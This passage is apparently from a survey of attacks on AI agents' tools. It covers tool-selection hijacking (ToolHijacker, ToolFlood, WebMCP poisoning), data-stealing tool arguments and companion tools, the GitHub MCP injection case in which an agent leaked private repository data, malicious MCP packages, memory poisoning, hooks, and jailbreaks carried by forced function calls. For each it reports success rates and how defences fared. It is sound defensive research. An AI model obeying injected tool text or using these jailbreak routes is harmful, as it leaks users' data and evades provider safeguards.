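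A developer might not notice this steering in ordinary testing, because the agent completes nearly as many tasks correctly even when a different company gets the business and the data. GPT-4.1 completed 81.0 percent of the tasks correctly when the two tool descriptions were identical, and 78.9 percent when one of them also included the most effective sentence.

The ten models in the full comparison date from 2024 and 2025. On average, they picked the tools with assertive claims 81.8 percent of the time and the originals 7.3 percent of the time.

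### ToolHijacker: one tool that wins both steps

Promoting a tool helps only if the model sees it, and when the catalogue is large, the retriever may leave it out. Shi and colleagues designed ToolHijacker, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, to get a single malicious tool both retrieved by the retriever and selected by the model. The attacker chooses a task in advance, such as checking the weather, and wants the agent to use the malicious tool for it however the user phrases the request.

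The experiments assumed an attacker who had no access to the model, the retriever or the tool library, did not know how many tools the retriever returns (k), and could not send the agent test requests. The attacker could only tune the tool's description against an imitation of such a system that they had built themselves, then publish the result.

The attack carried over to real systems when Shi and colleagues tested it on eight models and two collections of tools, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. They used seven tasks per collection and a hundred phrasings of each task. An agent running GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.43 percent of the time on MetaTool and 85.14 percent on ToolBench. Without the attack, it picked a correct tool at least 98 percent of the time on both. The researchers also built a version that used the internal workings of open models to tune the text.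 Both versions succeeded at least 70 percent of the time with every model. In a smaller test with one task and four retrievers, both succeeded at least 95 percent of the time.

The attack needs text that works on both the retriever and the model. Shi and colleagues wrote a part of the tool's description for each, then tested the parts separately and together on one task with GPT-4o. The retrieval part alone got the tool onto the list every time, but the model chose it in only 5 percent of cases. With the selection part alone, the tool made the list 65 percent of the time and the model chose it 63 percent of the time. With both parts, those rates rose to 100 percent and 99 percent, respectively.

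Familiar prompt injections did badly for the same reason. Shi and colleagues put five standard kinds into tool descriptions, and the best of them succeeded 32.14 percent of the time against GPT-4o on MetaTool. A blunt command has little to do with a question about the weather, so the retriever rarely returns the tool that contains it. Retrieval therefore happens to filter out crude attacks, but not malicious descriptions that stay on topic.

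### Why the usual defences missed it

Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker against StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that retrain the model to follow instructions only from the trusted part of its input. On MetaTool, the attack still succeeded 99.71 percent of the time against StruQ and 96.71 percent against SecAlign. The version of the attack that used open models' internals did slightly worse, but its success rate never dropped below 87 percent.

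The malicious descriptions read as explanations of what a tool does, with no obvious command that these models could have ignored. A model needs such descriptions to choose a tool, so a defence that made it disregard them would make it useless at choosing.

Detection did little better. Perplexity filters look for garbled or out-of-place passages by measuring how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Across both versions of the attack and both collections, a plain perplexity filter missed 27 of the 28 malicious descriptions. A stricter filter, which examined short stretches of text separately, missed 22. A third method, which checks whether a text stops a model from doing a simple known task, missed all 28. The exact rates mean little with only seven descriptions per version and collection, but all three methods missed most of the malicious descriptions.

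The newest of the eight models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, date from 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often a model from 2026 would make the same choice. Researchers have also tested related attacks on newer models, including one in which the model has no benign tool to choose.

### ToolFlood: crowding out the honest tools

In *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026), the attacker publishes enough tools to take all k places on the list, rather than trying to write the most persuasive description. The model then never sees a legitimate tool. In the museum example, three malicious tools with scores above 0.81 would be enough.

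Jawad and Brunel measure this with the domination rate, the share of requests for which every retrieved tool belongs to the attacker. For those requests, the model can avoid calling a malicious tool only by calling no tool.

The researchers tested the attack on a version of ToolBench with 11,759 legitimate tools, where each request retrieved a list of five. For each of ten tasks, they designed the malicious tools using one set of requests and measured the results on another. They added an average of 145 tools, about 1.2 percent of the catalogue, and these filled the entire list for 91 percent of requests. GPT-4o called a malicious tool 94.6 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-5-mini did so 95.0 percent of the time. With only 30 malicious tools, the list was still filled for 84 percent of requests. Adding 200 tools at random never filled it, so the attack depends on where the tools rank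 and not just on their number.

A better model offers little protection here, because the retriever has removed the legitimate tools before the model chooses. However, Jawad and Brunel targeted only particular tasks, and they assumed an open catalogue where anyone can publish hundreds of tools. They consider this realistic for several public MCP registries, where a publisher may need only a free account or a cheap domain name, but they exclude company catalogues that vet each tool.

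Jawad and Brunel also compared ToolFlood with two earlier attacks, the Attractive Metadata Attack and ToolTweak, which mainly tune a tool's metadata so that the model picks it at the selection step. With ten malicious tools in the smaller MetaTool catalogue, GPT-4o chose one of them 75 to 78 percent of the time under each attack. ToolFlood filled the whole list for 76 percent of requests, against 45 percent for the Attractive Metadata Attack and 28 percent for ToolTweak. The earlier attacks could therefore win most of the calls while legitimate tools were still on the list.

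They then tested six defences on ToolBench, with 100 malicious tools and GPT-4o:

| Defence | Malicious tool called | All five places taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Filter for prompt injections (Llama Prompt Guard) | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Adding keyword matching to the similarity score | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Favouring variety in the list | 74.6% | 40.2% |
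| Ranking partly by reputation | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0.0% |

The injection filter had no effect because the descriptions contained no instructions. Reputation helped somewhat, but Jawad and Brunel assigned the attacker a low reputation and every honest tool a perfect one. The operators of a real catalogue would have to find out which tools are honest.

The limit on publishers worked best, but the attacker's tools still received 41.4 percent of the calls. That is close to the 40 percent expected if the attacker held two of the five places and the model chose at random. All the malicious tools in this test came from a single account. An attacker with three accounts could fill all five places again, so the limit helps only if new identities are hard to create.

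### WebMCP: tools offered by web pages

WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to visiting AI agents. An online shop, for example, could offer tools for viewing the cart, applying a coupon and paying, so the agent wouldn't have to find and click the right buttons. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) lists a public trial in versions 149 to 156 and a planned release in version 157.

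Web pages often run scripts from other companies, such as advertisers. According to *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a security analysis of the draft, the tool list doesn't record where a tool came from. Any script on the page can therefore take a tool's name before the real tool is registered, or remove or replace another script's tool.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested what an attacker who controls such a script could do. They ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: saving an article, e-mailing a sales report, paying for an order and updating a driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data reached the attacker.

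| What the attacker did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed the real tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Removed the real tool and reused its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Added a tool described as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Added a tool with a very long description containing an instruction | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
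| Added a tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

No model ever called the neutral extra tool, so adding a tool was not enough to get it called. The rates of 94 and 100 percent came from replacing a tool that the agent needed, so the agent chose the right name but called the attacker's code.

Replacement succeeded every time against both the older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their successors. The effect of wording varied much more. When the attacker described the malicious tool as a required step, the success rate against Anthropic's models fell from 75 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Against OpenAI's models, it rose slightly, from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 78 percent for GPT-5.4.

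Replacing a real tool with a malicious one usually broke the user's task, which someone might notice. Lee and colleagues say this happened because their malicious tools didn't imitate the real tools' answers. A more careful attacker could return plausible results and let the task continue. In a separate test, replacing the tool before the agent started worked every time, but replacing it after the agent had fetched the tool list never worked.

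The study is less clear about which parts of the metadata affect a model's choice. A tool with a plausible business name succeeded 39 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues credit the name alone, but elsewhere they say the tool's description contained a warning. Marking a tool as read-only, with no other persuasion, succeeded 87 percent of the time in one experiment and 6 percent in another. The two experiments used different tool names, and Lee and colleagues don't fully explain the gap.

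Lee and colleagues reduced data theft to zero in the five main attacks with two simple defences. To stop attackers from replacing a tool, they tied each tool's name to its origin and rejected any tool with the same name from elsewhere. To counter persuasive wording, they restricted which data a third party's tool could receive. The agent still called the attacker's tool in most attempts, but it leaked no data.

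But they simulated the origin check outside the browser and used a substitute for Chrome's own version of WebMCP. Browsers normally treat a script from another company as part of the page that loads it, so a real defence would have to track which script registered each tool.

### Chrome's guidance

Chrome for Developers (2026) warns agent developers about instructions hidden in a website's tool definitions. It recommends limiting the agent to sites relevant to the task and scanning tool descriptions before the agent calls any tool. A separate model, ideally one that hasn't read the untrusted text, can check whether a planned call matches the user's request.

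These measures work better against persuasive wording than against tool replacement. A replacement tool can copy the original's name and description exactly, so a scanner finds nothing suspicious in them, and a call to the tool looks like what the user wanted.

Under the guidance, agents should also ask the user before important actions, and assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only label clearly indicates otherwise. A malicious tool can carry a false label. The MCP specification has a stricter rule, which is not to rely on labels from untrusted servers.

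Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests that tool authors use at most 500 characters for a description and 30 for a tool name. The long description that Lee and colleagues tested had 1,203 words, more than ten times the suggested length. An agent that enforced the limit would have rejected that description, but the limit is only advice to authors, and malicious ones can ignore it.

### When marketing becomes an attack

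Publishers all want agents to use their tools, and many of the methods that work are legitimate. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises that a tool's description state clearly what the tool does and when to use it, preferably by describing what it can do rather than giving the model orders. Li and colleagues found that renaming a confusing field can get a tool many more calls. That change probably benefits the user too.

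Faghih and colleagues see their results as both an opportunity for developers to promote their tools and a weakness that others can exploit. The kinds of promotion they tested deserve different treatment. A statement that someone maintains a tool can be true and useful, though the model can't check it. A demand that the model prefer one tool to all others contains no information about the tool, and it was the most effective single kind of promotion in their tests. A catalogue could ban such demands without much harm to honest developers, as long as it still let them explain when a tool is suitable.

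Ambiguous tool names are harder to judge. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides for the group that develops WebMCP, Huang (2025) imagines a shop that offers a tool called `finalizeCart`. The user wants to look over the cart, but the agent may buy its contents. Huang asks whether the shop or the agent is to blame, and says this isn't really a security concern. That is reasonable if the shop chose the name carelessly, but less convincing if the shop keeps the name because it knows it brings in accidental orders.

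ToolHijacker shows why the wording of a tool description can't settle whether it is part of an attack. Its descriptions stay on topic and are about as long as honest ones. The same text would be aggressive marketing for a working weather service but part of an attack if the tool steals data, and the difference lies in code that neither the retriever nor the model sees. In a comment on a W3C security discussion, Jones (2025) quotes a warning from the WebMCP documents that a tool's declared intent may not match its behaviour, and calls for a separate check of results against intent.

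With ToolFlood, even a harmless tool can be part of the attack, because the damage comes from the combined effect of many tools hiding competing ones. An agent that reads five descriptions can't tell that one publisher wrote them all. A catalogue's operator can detect this more easily, since it can verify publishers' identities, limit how many places each one takes, and test what their tools do.

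## Attacks through tool arguments, tool results and tool code

Once an agent picks a tool, the model writes the arguments, the tool's code runs, and the result goes back into the context. An attacker can exploit each step. Arguments can carry private data to someone who shouldn't have it, code can do harm that never appears in the model's context, and a result can change what the agent does next.

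### Tools that ask for more than they need

A tool's code normally can't see the conversation that led to the call. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that steal an agent's context. It explains that a tool running with the agent's permissions may be able to open saved preferences, documents and the list of installed tools itself, because these usually sit in files. But the tool receives the user's current request and the conversation so far only if the model copies them into an argument.

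Suppose a tool for looking up a museum's opening hours needs only the museum's name and a date, but its schema also includes the visitor's home address, supposedly for estimating the journey. A model that finds the address earlier in the conversation may well fill it in, which sends it to the tool's publisher while the user receives correct opening hours. Checking the format of the call would not reveal a problem, because the call matches the schema. An honest developer could also request the address to offer travel times, so whether the parameter is too broad depends on what the tool is for and what happens to the data afterwards.

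Li, Cui and colleagues tested a similar attack in *Les Dissonances*, a paper from the NDSS security conference of February 2026. They built a tool, described as checking the location in a search for the nearest airport, that also requested the user's current address. The tool received the address whenever the agent had it in its context. The request could be in the tool's description, in a parameter's description, or just in a parameter's name. Kosman had already extracted a private file from Cursor using only a parameter name.

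Jia and colleagues designed a malicious tool to steal the user's request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools. The tool's description presented these as information it needed to work properly, rather than ordering the agent to hand them over. Jia and colleagues report that the attack stayed effective when the victim's agent ran on a different model from the one they had used to prepare the attack.

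The tested defences did not stop the attack. As with ToolHijacker, the description contained no explicit instruction for a detector to find. Models retrained to resist manipulated descriptions often got worse at choosing tools for ordinary tasks. Locking or encrypting the agent's files doesn't help either, because the agent itself reads the data and passes it on.

Agents also share too much data when nobody is attacking them. *AgentRaft* (2026), which presents an automated method for finding such leaks, traces them to the way agents chain tools. For example, an agent asked to e-mail part of a file may read the file with one tool and then pass too much of it, including private information, to the e-mail tool. A monitor therefore can't treat surplus data in an argument as proof of a malicious tool.

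### Companion tools that collect and falsify data

ToolHijacker and ToolFlood, the attacks on tool selection, displace legitimate tools. Li, Cui and colleagues studied malicious tools that get the agent to call them just before or after a legitimate tool, while still using that tool.

Many tools accept input only in a particular form. For example, a tool that fetches financial news needs a company's stock ticker, not its name. An attacker can present a malicious tool as a way to convert names to tickers, and the agent then calls it before the news tool. In the researchers' test, the agent did this even though its underlying model could have supplied the ticker itself. An attacker can also present a malicious tool as a way to check or tidy up the legitimate tool's output, and the agent then calls it afterward. Presenting the tool as a way to handle errors works similarly, since agents look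 for help when a call fails.

From either position, the malicious tool can collect whatever the agent puts into its arguments, including results from tools that ran earlier. It can also falsify data, changing what the honest tool receives if it runs first or what the agent reads if it runs second. Li, Cui and colleagues call the combination "cross-tool harvesting and polluting". One of their tools, described as validating financial data, raised the stock prices in it by 10 percent. In another run, a request about Netflix went out with Nike's ticker, so the honest tool returned accurate data about Nike instead.

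To find out how many real tools were exposed, the researchers took 66 from the public collections of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used agent frameworks. They wrote a program, Chord, that produced a malicious companion for each tool and ran an agent on tasks that called for the real one. Chord tested each position five times, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They confirmed the results by hand.

| Position of the malicious tool | Agent called it alongside the real tool | It collected data | It falsified data |
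|---|---|---|---|
| Before the real tool | 47 of 66 | 45 of 66 | 35 of 66 |
| After the real tool | 35 of 66 | 31 of 66 | 25 of 66 |
| Either position | 50 of 66 | 48 of 66 | 45 of 66 |

A tool counted as exposed even if the attack worked in only one of the five runs. For the typical exposed tool, the attack got the agent to call the companion in all five runs when the companion came first, and in three or four when it came second. Falsifying data was less reliable, and for about half of the tools open to it, it worked in only one run.

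The 66 tools are also not a random sample, because the researchers started with 281 and dropped those that required payment or a complicated setup. They assumed the malicious companion was already among the agent's tools, so the figures don't include the chance that a developer would install one. They consider this assumption realistic because both frameworks let developers import tools in bundles, which can hide a malicious tool among many useful ones.

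Four existing defences made little difference in a smaller test with ten of the tools. With the companion in first position, the agent called it 78 percent of the time without a defence and between 60 and 77 percent with one. Data collection succeeded 49 percent of the time without a defence and 50 to 59 percent with one. One of the four, AirGapAgent, is designed specifically to limit arguments to what a task needs. Li, Cui and colleagues explain that such defences look for behaviour that doesn't fit the task, but a companion tool's requests and answers do fit it, as when a ticker converter asks for a company name.

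### Results that redirect the agent

A companion tool can do damage by returning a false number, without giving any instruction. A result can also contain text that directs the agent's next step. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where defences for MCP are placed, describes tools that disguise hostile output as legitimate responses. An agent's normal operation includes at least three kinds of response that can serve as this disguise.

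An attacker can write text in a tool result to look like a message from the user. Ye and colleagues found that models identify who is speaking largely by how a text reads, so a model may give a sentence in a search result some of the authority of a real request if it reads like a follow-up from the user.

An instruction injected through a tool result can also be disguised as an error for the agent to fix. If a museum search fails with a message that it needs the user's e-mail address, the agent may supply the address to finish its task, without questioning the message as a new request.

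Finally, the text can direct the agent to another tool or document. Legitimate results routinely do this too, for example by including links to open. If the text is malicious, the agent makes the harmful call to a different tool, often one the user trusts, and the tool that returned the text does nothing further.

In each case, the text could come from the tool's publisher or from a third party. Removing the tool ends the attack only if the publisher is malicious. If the text comes from a third party, replacing the tool with another that reads the same content does not stop the attack.

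### The GitHub case: an honest tool and a hostile bug report

The best-known example with a non-malicious tool involves GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and edit a user's repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and documents. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how a stranger could use the server to reach private repositories.

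The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. Anyone can file an "issue", usually a bug report or a suggestion, on a public repository, so the researchers filed one that contained hidden instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

The agent read the issue and followed its instructions. It fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

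The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own repositories, and nobody lost any data. No tool was malicious. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the attack didn't exploit a bug in the server, which could read private repositories because it worked on the user's account. The owner was entitled to make every call the agent made. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by changing the server alone, because the fault lay in an agent that could read strangers' text, see private data and publish in the same session.

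Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, though many users turn this off. To stop the attack, even a user who left it on would have had to notice that a request about bug reports had led the agent to read an unrelated repository.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a check to its server that scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, access keys and similar secrets. GitHub acknowledged that issues and other public text can trick agents into pasting such credentials into calls. The check should catch many of these leaks, since access keys often have a recognisable format. It would probably have missed what leaked in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad has no such format.

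### The Postmark look-alike: an honest description and dishonest code

In September 2025, a malicious MCP server named `postmark-mcp` stole real e-mails. The server, published on npm, let agents send messages through Postmark, an e-mail delivery service. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's public repository. The first fifteen versions worked as promised, but the next added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an address the publisher controlled.

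Postmark confirmed that the package was stealing users' e-mails. The company said it had no connection with the package and had never published an MCP server on npm before the incident.

The theft required no prompt injection. The code printed in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) shows a tool with ordinary parameters such as recipient, subject and text, but none for a blind copy. After the model filled in the right address, the tool added the blind-copy recipient and returned a message that the e-mail had been sent successfully. In Invariant Labs' earlier e-mail demonstration, a careful user could have spotted the wrong recipient in the arguments. Here, the arguments were correct, so a user could not have detected the theft from an approval window that displayed all of them.

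Accounts differ on how long users had trusted the package. Koi's report suggests that it had been in use for months. But according to Snyk, a software security company, the first version appeared on 15 September and the last on 17 September, and the package was gone by 25 September. All the clean versions must therefore have come out within about two days. That is little time to earn trust, although a run of harmless versions may still reassure someone who checks the package's history.

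The amount of stolen mail is unknown. Paubox, which sells secure e-mail services, puts total downloads at 1,643. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth of them were in active use, at about 300 organisations that each sent 10 to 50 e-mails a day. Those guesses imply 3,000 to 15,000 copied e-mails a day. Removing the package from npm didn't remove it from users' computers, so it could keep copying e-mails until each user deleted it.

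### MalTool: what harmful tool code can do

The Postmark package misused data that the agent had passed to it. Tool code can do more than that, because it often runs on the user's computer with the same access to files as the agent. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, studied this part of the problem systematically. They list thirteen harmful behaviours in three groups:

- Five expose or misuse confidential data. For example, a tool can send the agent's saved memory to an outside server, or find the user's access keys and run up charges with them.
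- Four tamper with data or programs, such as inserting false records into the agent's memory, deleting files or downloading further malicious code.
- Four make the agent slow or unusable, by occupying the processor, delaying the answer or encrypting the files it depends on.

The researchers built two collections of malicious tools to test whether scanners could recognise them. The first contains 1,300 tools, 100 for each of the thirteen harmful actions, and each tool does nothing else. For the second, they added harmful code to 5,727 real tools from public MCP directories. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all of them did both their advertised job and the harm. Language models wrote the harmful code for a few cents per tool, and safety training didn't prevent this, even in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

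Hu and colleagues then ran six scanners on both collections and on 1,147 honest repositories. Averaged over the thirteen behaviours and all the repositories, their results come to the following:

| Scanner | Purely malicious tools missed | Real tools with harmful code missed | Honest repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | over 99% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
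| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 1% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| All six together | 26% | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal, which combines many commercial antivirus programs, found almost nothing. Antivirus software is good at recognising known malware, but this code was new. Much of it also does things that legitimate tools do, such as reading a file or contacting a server. Whether that is harmful depends on whose file it is and who the server belongs to.

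Running all six scanners and rejecting anything that any of them flags lets through only 8 percent of the altered real tools, but it also rejects two thirds of the benign repositories. A directory that applied this rule would therefore lose most of its catalogue. Hu and colleagues report an accuracy of 81 percent for the combination. Labelling everything malicious would be right 86 percent of the time, because malicious tools far outnumber benign repositories in their data.

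Cisco's scanner had the fewest false positives of the scanners designed for agent tools. It missed only 5 percent of the purely malicious tools that sent their input to an outside server, but it missed all of those that inserted false records into a database or overused the processor.

These tests looked at each tool in isolation, whereas Koi says it caught the Postmark look-alike by noticing that a new version behaved differently from earlier ones. This comparison can work even if the new behaviour would look innocent in a different program, but it requires a clean earlier version.

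### Instructions that stay in memory

A hostile tool result normally disappears from the context when the session ends. But many agents keep information between sessions, such as the user's preferences and summaries of past work, and load it again when it seems relevant. If an agent saves part of a hostile result, that text can influence later tasks unrelated to the original one.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. If an agent without memory believes the e-mail, it might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may record the claim as a preference and forward every invoice from then on. By then, the record looks like something the user once said, and the original e-mail is no longer in the context.

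The researchers tested five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks covering office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. They added hostile text to one tool result in each sequence, then let the agent continue with its ordinary tasks. Each new task started with an empty context, so the text could influence later tasks only through memory. All five systems were susceptible, but to very different degrees.

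Yang and colleagues also distinguish two ways the text can come back. In the first, the agent loads the record it originally saved. In the second, the agent acts on that record, and the memory system saves an account of what the agent did as a new record containing the same instruction. Deleting only the original record would then leave copies behind.

An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory without breaking into it, because the agent saves corrupted input as part of its regular operations, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026). *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about their users, and that warnings in the prompt protected some models better than others.

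Instructions stored in an agent's memory can change how it uses tools in later tasks. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions about tool use into agents' memories, cleared the conversation and then assigned harmless tasks. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two frameworks. The agents followed an instruction to prefer a risky tool in 97 to 100 percent of trials, and one to carry out steps in an unsafe order in 53 to 69 percent. Without a malicious memory, they never did either. Telling the agent to correct its behaviour failed every time, presumably because the instruction was still in memory and could be loaded again.

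Xu and colleagues planted the instructions by interacting directly with the agent, not through a tool's result. Their rates therefore apply to instructions already in memory. An attacker using a hostile web page would first have to get the page's text saved there.

Designers can reduce the risk by having agents save and load less, but this can make the agents worse at long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the generous saving and loading that helps with such tasks also gives attackers more opportunities. It also reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory. One reason may be that defences that inspect incoming tool results don't check text loaded from the agent's own records.

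### Hooks that run without the model

An attack can also persist in configuration files, as when the npm malware added its own MCP server to coding assistants' settings. Hooks can even run a command without involving the model.

A hook is an entry in an agent's configuration that makes the software around the model run a command when a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session or a change to a file. Programmers use hooks for routine tasks like formatting code after each edit. The model doesn't select the command, and its context may contain no record that the command ran.

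Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, examined harmless plugins whose publishers add hooks in a later update. They found that Claude Code loaded the new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval again. This resembles changing a tool description after approval, but the computer runs a hook as a command, whereas a model might ignore an instruction in a description.

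The researchers ran 1,000 tests on seven agent products, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenClaw, with five different model backends. In 770 of them, the hook achieved its full effect, such as collecting credentials or changing files. The success rate ranged from 52.5 percent in Claude Code to 92.5 percent in Hermes, and no product explicitly blocked any run. The tests assumed that the user had installed the plugin and received the update. Attacks failed more often when they needed a network connection back to the attacker or changes that survived a restart, because some products restrict these.

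Li, Zhang and colleagues took 50 attacker goals from MCPTox and pursued each in two ways in Claude Code. In the first, a hook inserted the malicious tool description into the context, but the model still had to act on it. This worked 28 times. In the second, the hook carried out the action itself, which worked 46 times. Better training could lower the first number but would do little about the second, since the model has no opportunity to refuse.

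Scanning the plugins beforehand caught only some of them. Microsoft Defender detected none of the 40 malicious plugins tested. Three scanners together, including one with rules written for hooks, missed 19.

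## Jailbreaks carried by function calls

The attacks described so far target the agent's user. Function calls, as tool calls used to be named, can also carry jailbreaks, which target the provider's policy.

The attacker is usually a developer who calls the model through the provider's API and therefore controls the tool definitions, the tool results and the conversation history. A user of a chat product usually controls only their own messages.

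### Why an argument may contain what a reply would not

A function call's arguments can include free text, such as the `body` field of an e-mail tool, which can hold anything the model could have written in a chat reply. If the model's safety training affects that field less than its replies, a request that it would refuse in chat may succeed there. The tool doesn't have to work, because the attacker can read the argument before the tool runs.

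In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) jailbroke models by defining a function with an argument meant for the harmful text and forcing the model to call it. An earlier team had tried to jailbreak GPT-4 through functions and failed. Wu and colleagues think that team failed because it looked for the harmful text in the model's final reply rather than in the function's arguments.

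The tests used 50 harmful requests on six models, with GPT-4 judging the answers. With one attempt per request, the attack succeeded 58 percent of the time against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 80 to 98 percent of the time against GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B. Allowing up to five attempts raised the average success rate across the six models from 85 to 97 percent.

Wu and colleagues give three reasons the attack works. Providers may have done less safety training on function calls than on chat. Developers can force the model to call a function, which prevents it from refusing in a plain reply as it usually would. Safety filters also may not inspect the arguments of function calls. Gemini's filter stopped about a third of the harmful requests in tests of two text-based jailbreaks, but none in the function-call attack.

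To examine the first two causes, they repeated the attack under different conditions:

| Model | Call forced | Model free not to call | Same text in a chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

The evidence is clearest for the effect of forced calls. GPT-4o almost never produced harmful text when it could choose whether to call the function, so forcing the call accounts for nearly all of the attack's success against that model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro still produced harmful text about a third of the time when they had that choice, but rarely did in chat. Weaker safety training for function arguments could explain that difference. The chat test alone can't show this, because moving the text into a chat message also removes the forced call.

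### The defences tried in 2024

When a developer forces a model to call a function, the model can still refuse by writing the refusal into the argument. Wu and colleagues tested an instruction telling the model to do this if the function looked harmful. Putting the instruction at the end of the function's description reduced the attack's success rate to zero for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 10 percent for GPT-4. Putting it at the end of the user's message worked equally well for every model except GPT-4o, against which the attack still succeeded half the time.

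This shows that the models could recognise the harm. The instruction is difficult to use as a defence because the attacker writes both the function's description and the user's message, so the provider would have to add it after receiving them. The researchers didn't test an attacker who tried to counteract the instruction.

They discuss three other defences. A provider could let the model decide whether to call a function, but honest developers use forced calls to make their applications reliable. The provider could extend safety training to function calls, but this would cost money and might reduce accuracy. It could also filter arguments, but an attacker might have the model encode the text in a form the filter can't read.

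### How newer models respond

*Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 attack on six commercial models, using two sets of harmful requests and up to five attempts per request. GPT-4o still produced harmful text for 90 percent of the requests in one set and 98 percent in the other. The rates were lower for GPT-5.4, at 48 and 59 percent, and lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 26 and 5 percent. Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash produced harmful text for 84 to 98 percent of the requests.

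An attack published in 2024 still worked on several models released well after it. The two studies used different requests and judges, but their similar results for GPT-4o suggest the comparison is reasonable. When Liu and colleagues scored the same attack with a second, independent classifier, the averages changed by less than three percentage points.

To test how much the function call itself contributes, they also delivered their own attack, without any conversation history, both through function calling and as ordinary text. On average, it succeeded 92 percent of the time with function calling and 42 percent without. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never succeeded as ordinary text but succeeded 88 percent of the time through function calls. Against DeepSeek V4 Flash, it succeeded 96 percent of the time either way.

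One possible reason is that the requirement to fill in a field correctly may compete with the requirement to refuse, because tool definitions can appear next to the rules with the highest priority. They do in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that the researchers could inspect, where a developer's definitions appear in the system role. Anthropic's API also puts tool definitions in the system prompt. Liu and colleagues present this explanation as one interpretation, and commercial models may work differently.

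The paper's main finding is that, in a conversation with several steps, an attacker can spread harmful intent across tool definitions, tool results and the conversation history, so that a check on any single message misses it.

### FCGuard: checking the whole exchange

Liu and colleagues first tried conventional defences against their multi-step attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack succeeded 98 percent of the time without a defence. A separate model that screened each input for jailbreaks lowered the success rate only to 96 percent, and a general safety reminder in the system prompt lowered it to 82 percent. Combining both with a length limit and less random output still left it at 78 percent.

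The screening model did better against one text-only jailbreak, reducing its success rate from 90 to 56 percent. But the success rate of another, which disguised requests in classical Chinese, fell only from 90 to 86 percent. Screening messages one at a time therefore has weaknesses unrelated to function calls.

The researchers then built a prototype defence called FCGuard. It is an instruction in the system prompt telling the model to examine the whole exchange before acting, including the tool definitions, the arguments, the tool results and the earlier conversation. The model should refuse if these together reveal a harmful purpose. Success rates on one of the two sets of requests were as follows:

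| Model | 2024 attack | With FCGuard | Multi-step attack | With FCGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 84% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 4% | 100% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 44% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

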